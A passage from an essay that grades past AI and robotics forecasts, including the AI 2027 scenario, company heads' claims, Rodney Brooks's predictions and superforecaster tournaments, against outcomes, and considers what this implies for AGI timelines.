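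On most other measures, events have moved more slowly than in the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared each numerical prediction with the outcome. In February 2026 they estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised the estimate to roughly 75%. At 75%, progress that takes a year in the scenario takes sixteen months in reality.

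That figure depends on how they combine the predictions. In February they first grouped predictions by category. Counting every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they considered this a worse measure. They also graded their own predictions. Still, the scenario, which many readers took for science fiction, has so far been off by months.

Company heads do much worse if one looks only at their boldest remarks. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five famous predictions by September 2026 and counted four as misses:

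- Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Dario Amodei's that AI would be writing 90% of code by then
- Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025
- Geoffrey Hinton's, from 2016, that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years.

The only hit was Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win olympiad gold by 2025.

These verdicts call for some caution because the site is anonymous, uses AI models to check its judgments, and picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are more likely to fail than ordinary ones. It also marks Hinton wrong because the number of American radiologists grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023. But Hinton claimed that software would read scans better than people. He may have been wrong about that too, but the number of radiologists can't show it, because hospitals can employ more of them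 even if software reads scans better.

The Ledger's misses are compatible with Todd's rule, since a forecast that comes true a year late still counts as a miss on its original date. For AGI, it matters how the delay grows with the length of the forecast, and eighteen months of short forecasts can't show that. If company heads' forecasts usually come true up to a year late, a forecast of five years should come true in five or six. If things take up to three times as long as they say, it could take fifteen years.

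### Driving, laundry and humanoids

In 2016, researchers gave robots a 50% chance of folding laundry as well as a shop employee by early 2022. That forecast was at least four years too early, even if Sunday Robotics' July 2026 trial counts as a success.

The LEGO forecast, for late 2024, was also too early. When AI Impacts repeated the question in late 2023, respondents still expected to wait at least six more years. The other dates forecast in 2016, for truck drivers (2027) and the two-legged race (2028), have not arrived yet.

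Musk's predictions about self-driving cars and humanoid robots have been less accurate. In October 2016 he said that a Tesla would drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017, and in April 2019 he expected more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla did not carry paying passengers without a driver until June 2025, and then only in one city, with an employee in the front passenger seat. In 2024 Musk said that Tesla would have "genuinely useful" humanoids working in its factories in 2025, but in January 2026 he told investors that the robot was still in development and doing no significant work there.

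Rodney Brooks expected slower progress. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and space travel, and he has scored them every January since. In most of them, he predicts that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year. Such a forecast is wrong only if the event happens before that year, so a sceptic who makes one will look right as long as progress is slow, even if the event never happens.

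One of Brooks's forecasts appears to have been too pessimistic. He wrote that no driverless taxi service in a major American city would let passengers choose where to get in and out before 2032, even within a limited area. Waymo opened such a service to the public in San Francisco in 2024. Its cars can still get advice from remote staff, so whether this counts depends partly on what "driverless" means. Brooks also expected no generally available dexterous robot hands before 2030, a forecast that can't be judged yet.

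Forecasts may be too slow for software and too fast for robots. In the 2016 survey, the same respondents expected slower progress than occurred on code, essays and mathematics, and faster progress than occurred on laundry and LEGO. The 2022 tournament gives this pattern some indirect support, because forecasters who underestimated AI also overestimated two other physical technologies that, like robots, depend on factories and investment. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that machines removed about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, compared with their forecasts of $4.50 and $3.50.

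But this pattern is based on few cases. Only two of the 2016 robot forecasts have reached their predicted dates, and few people answered either question. The other well-known wrong forecasts about robots came from people who were selling them, and company heads were too optimistic about software as well. Brooks was too pessimistic about taxis. A forecast's accuracy may therefore depend as much on who made it as on whether it concerned software or machines.

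The pattern may also be out of date. By 2023, researchers had moved their laundry forecast to between 2028 and 2030. If independent tests confirm Sunday's result and show that the robot can keep up with a shop employee, that forecast was at least two years too late. Researchers may have become more cautious after the disappointments of the 2010s, just before robots started to improve quickly.

### How far this carries over to AGI

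Experts may have underestimated AI, and AGI may come sooner than they say, but the mathematics results are a reason not to move every date by the same amount. In the 2024 ESPAI, respondents put high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 2042, twelve years before they expected AI to solve a famous unsolved mathematics problem. AI now appears to have solved one, while robots still fail at nearly half of the household jobs in Figure's trial. Respondents were wrong about the order as well as the date, so we can infer little about when HLMI will arrive from the early mathematics result.

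Machines may also find it unusually easy to improve at mathematics, because a computer can check a proof and give the model instant feedback. *Understanding AI* suggests that AI might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

Most of the graded forecasts are about benchmarks, which favour tasks that a computer can mark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks overstate what AI can do at work. He uses data that OpenAI and Google have released on how their own staff use AI. On OpenAI's real internal tasks, the length of work that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would imply. Four months at one company is a short record, and Anthropic has not released comparable data. But if Naam is right, forecasters can underestimate how fast AI improves on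 benchmarks while overestimating how fast it becomes able to do people's jobs.

The economic forecasts fit this view fairly well. Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on employment and growth by now, and Todd agrees that they were right, although they underestimated the models themselves. The effect may have been small because companies take years to reorganise around a new tool. That would have no bearing on the HLMI date, because survey respondents were told to ignore adoption. Or the models may be less useful than their scores suggest, which would be a reason to expect HLMI later.

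It is also unclear whether people who forecast well over a year or two do so over twenty. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. That doesn't show whether they can forecast events in 2050. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant link between people's accuracy on short-run questions and the risks they expected by 2100. Those forecasts were about catastrophe rather than AGI, but they show that short-run accuracy may reveal little about someone's views on the distant future.

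The misses on AI justify trusting the superforecasters less when they give low probabilities for the next few years. On the four AI questions scored so far, the superforecasters had given what happened an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts had given it 24.6%. In the same tournament, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and the experts gave 9%. Both groups answered in 2022, before ChatGPT was released.
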